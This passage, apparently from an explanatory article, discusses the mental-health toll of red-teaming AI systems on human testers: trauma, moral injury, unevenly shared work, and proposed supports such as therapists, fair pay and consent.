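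Red teamers have to look at the harmful material they find, and most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said they had to look after their own mental health, and another compared hours of labeling such material to sitting through a psychological experiment.

The burden can also fall unevenly. A woman at an e-commerce company said that men had originally done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. After some of the men complained that the work was affecting their private lives, managers gradually gave all of it to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit.

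Research has found that some content moderators develop post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to violent or abusive material, and red teamers may face a similar danger. Gillespie and colleagues think red teaming adds another strain, because the tester has to invent the abuse as well as look at it. Someone who spends a morning thinking like a trafficker may suffer moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own conscience. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the loss of self that undercover police officers sometimes experience. There is still little research on red teamers themselves.

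Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Other organizers have used content warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. Offering a therapist may not be enough. When organizers of the Defcon event pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call, Gillespie and colleagues replied that people who need help don't always ask for it.

Abuse specialists may cope with red teaming better than most people, since many have done similar work for years and know when to stop, but some may have left their old jobs to get away from it. A company can spare them part of the strain. For example, it can ask a former child-abuse investigator to explain how offenders approach children rather than have her play the offender for an afternoon. If she finds the work unbearable and leaves, the company loses what she learned from years of cases, which a new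 recruit can't pick up from her reports.
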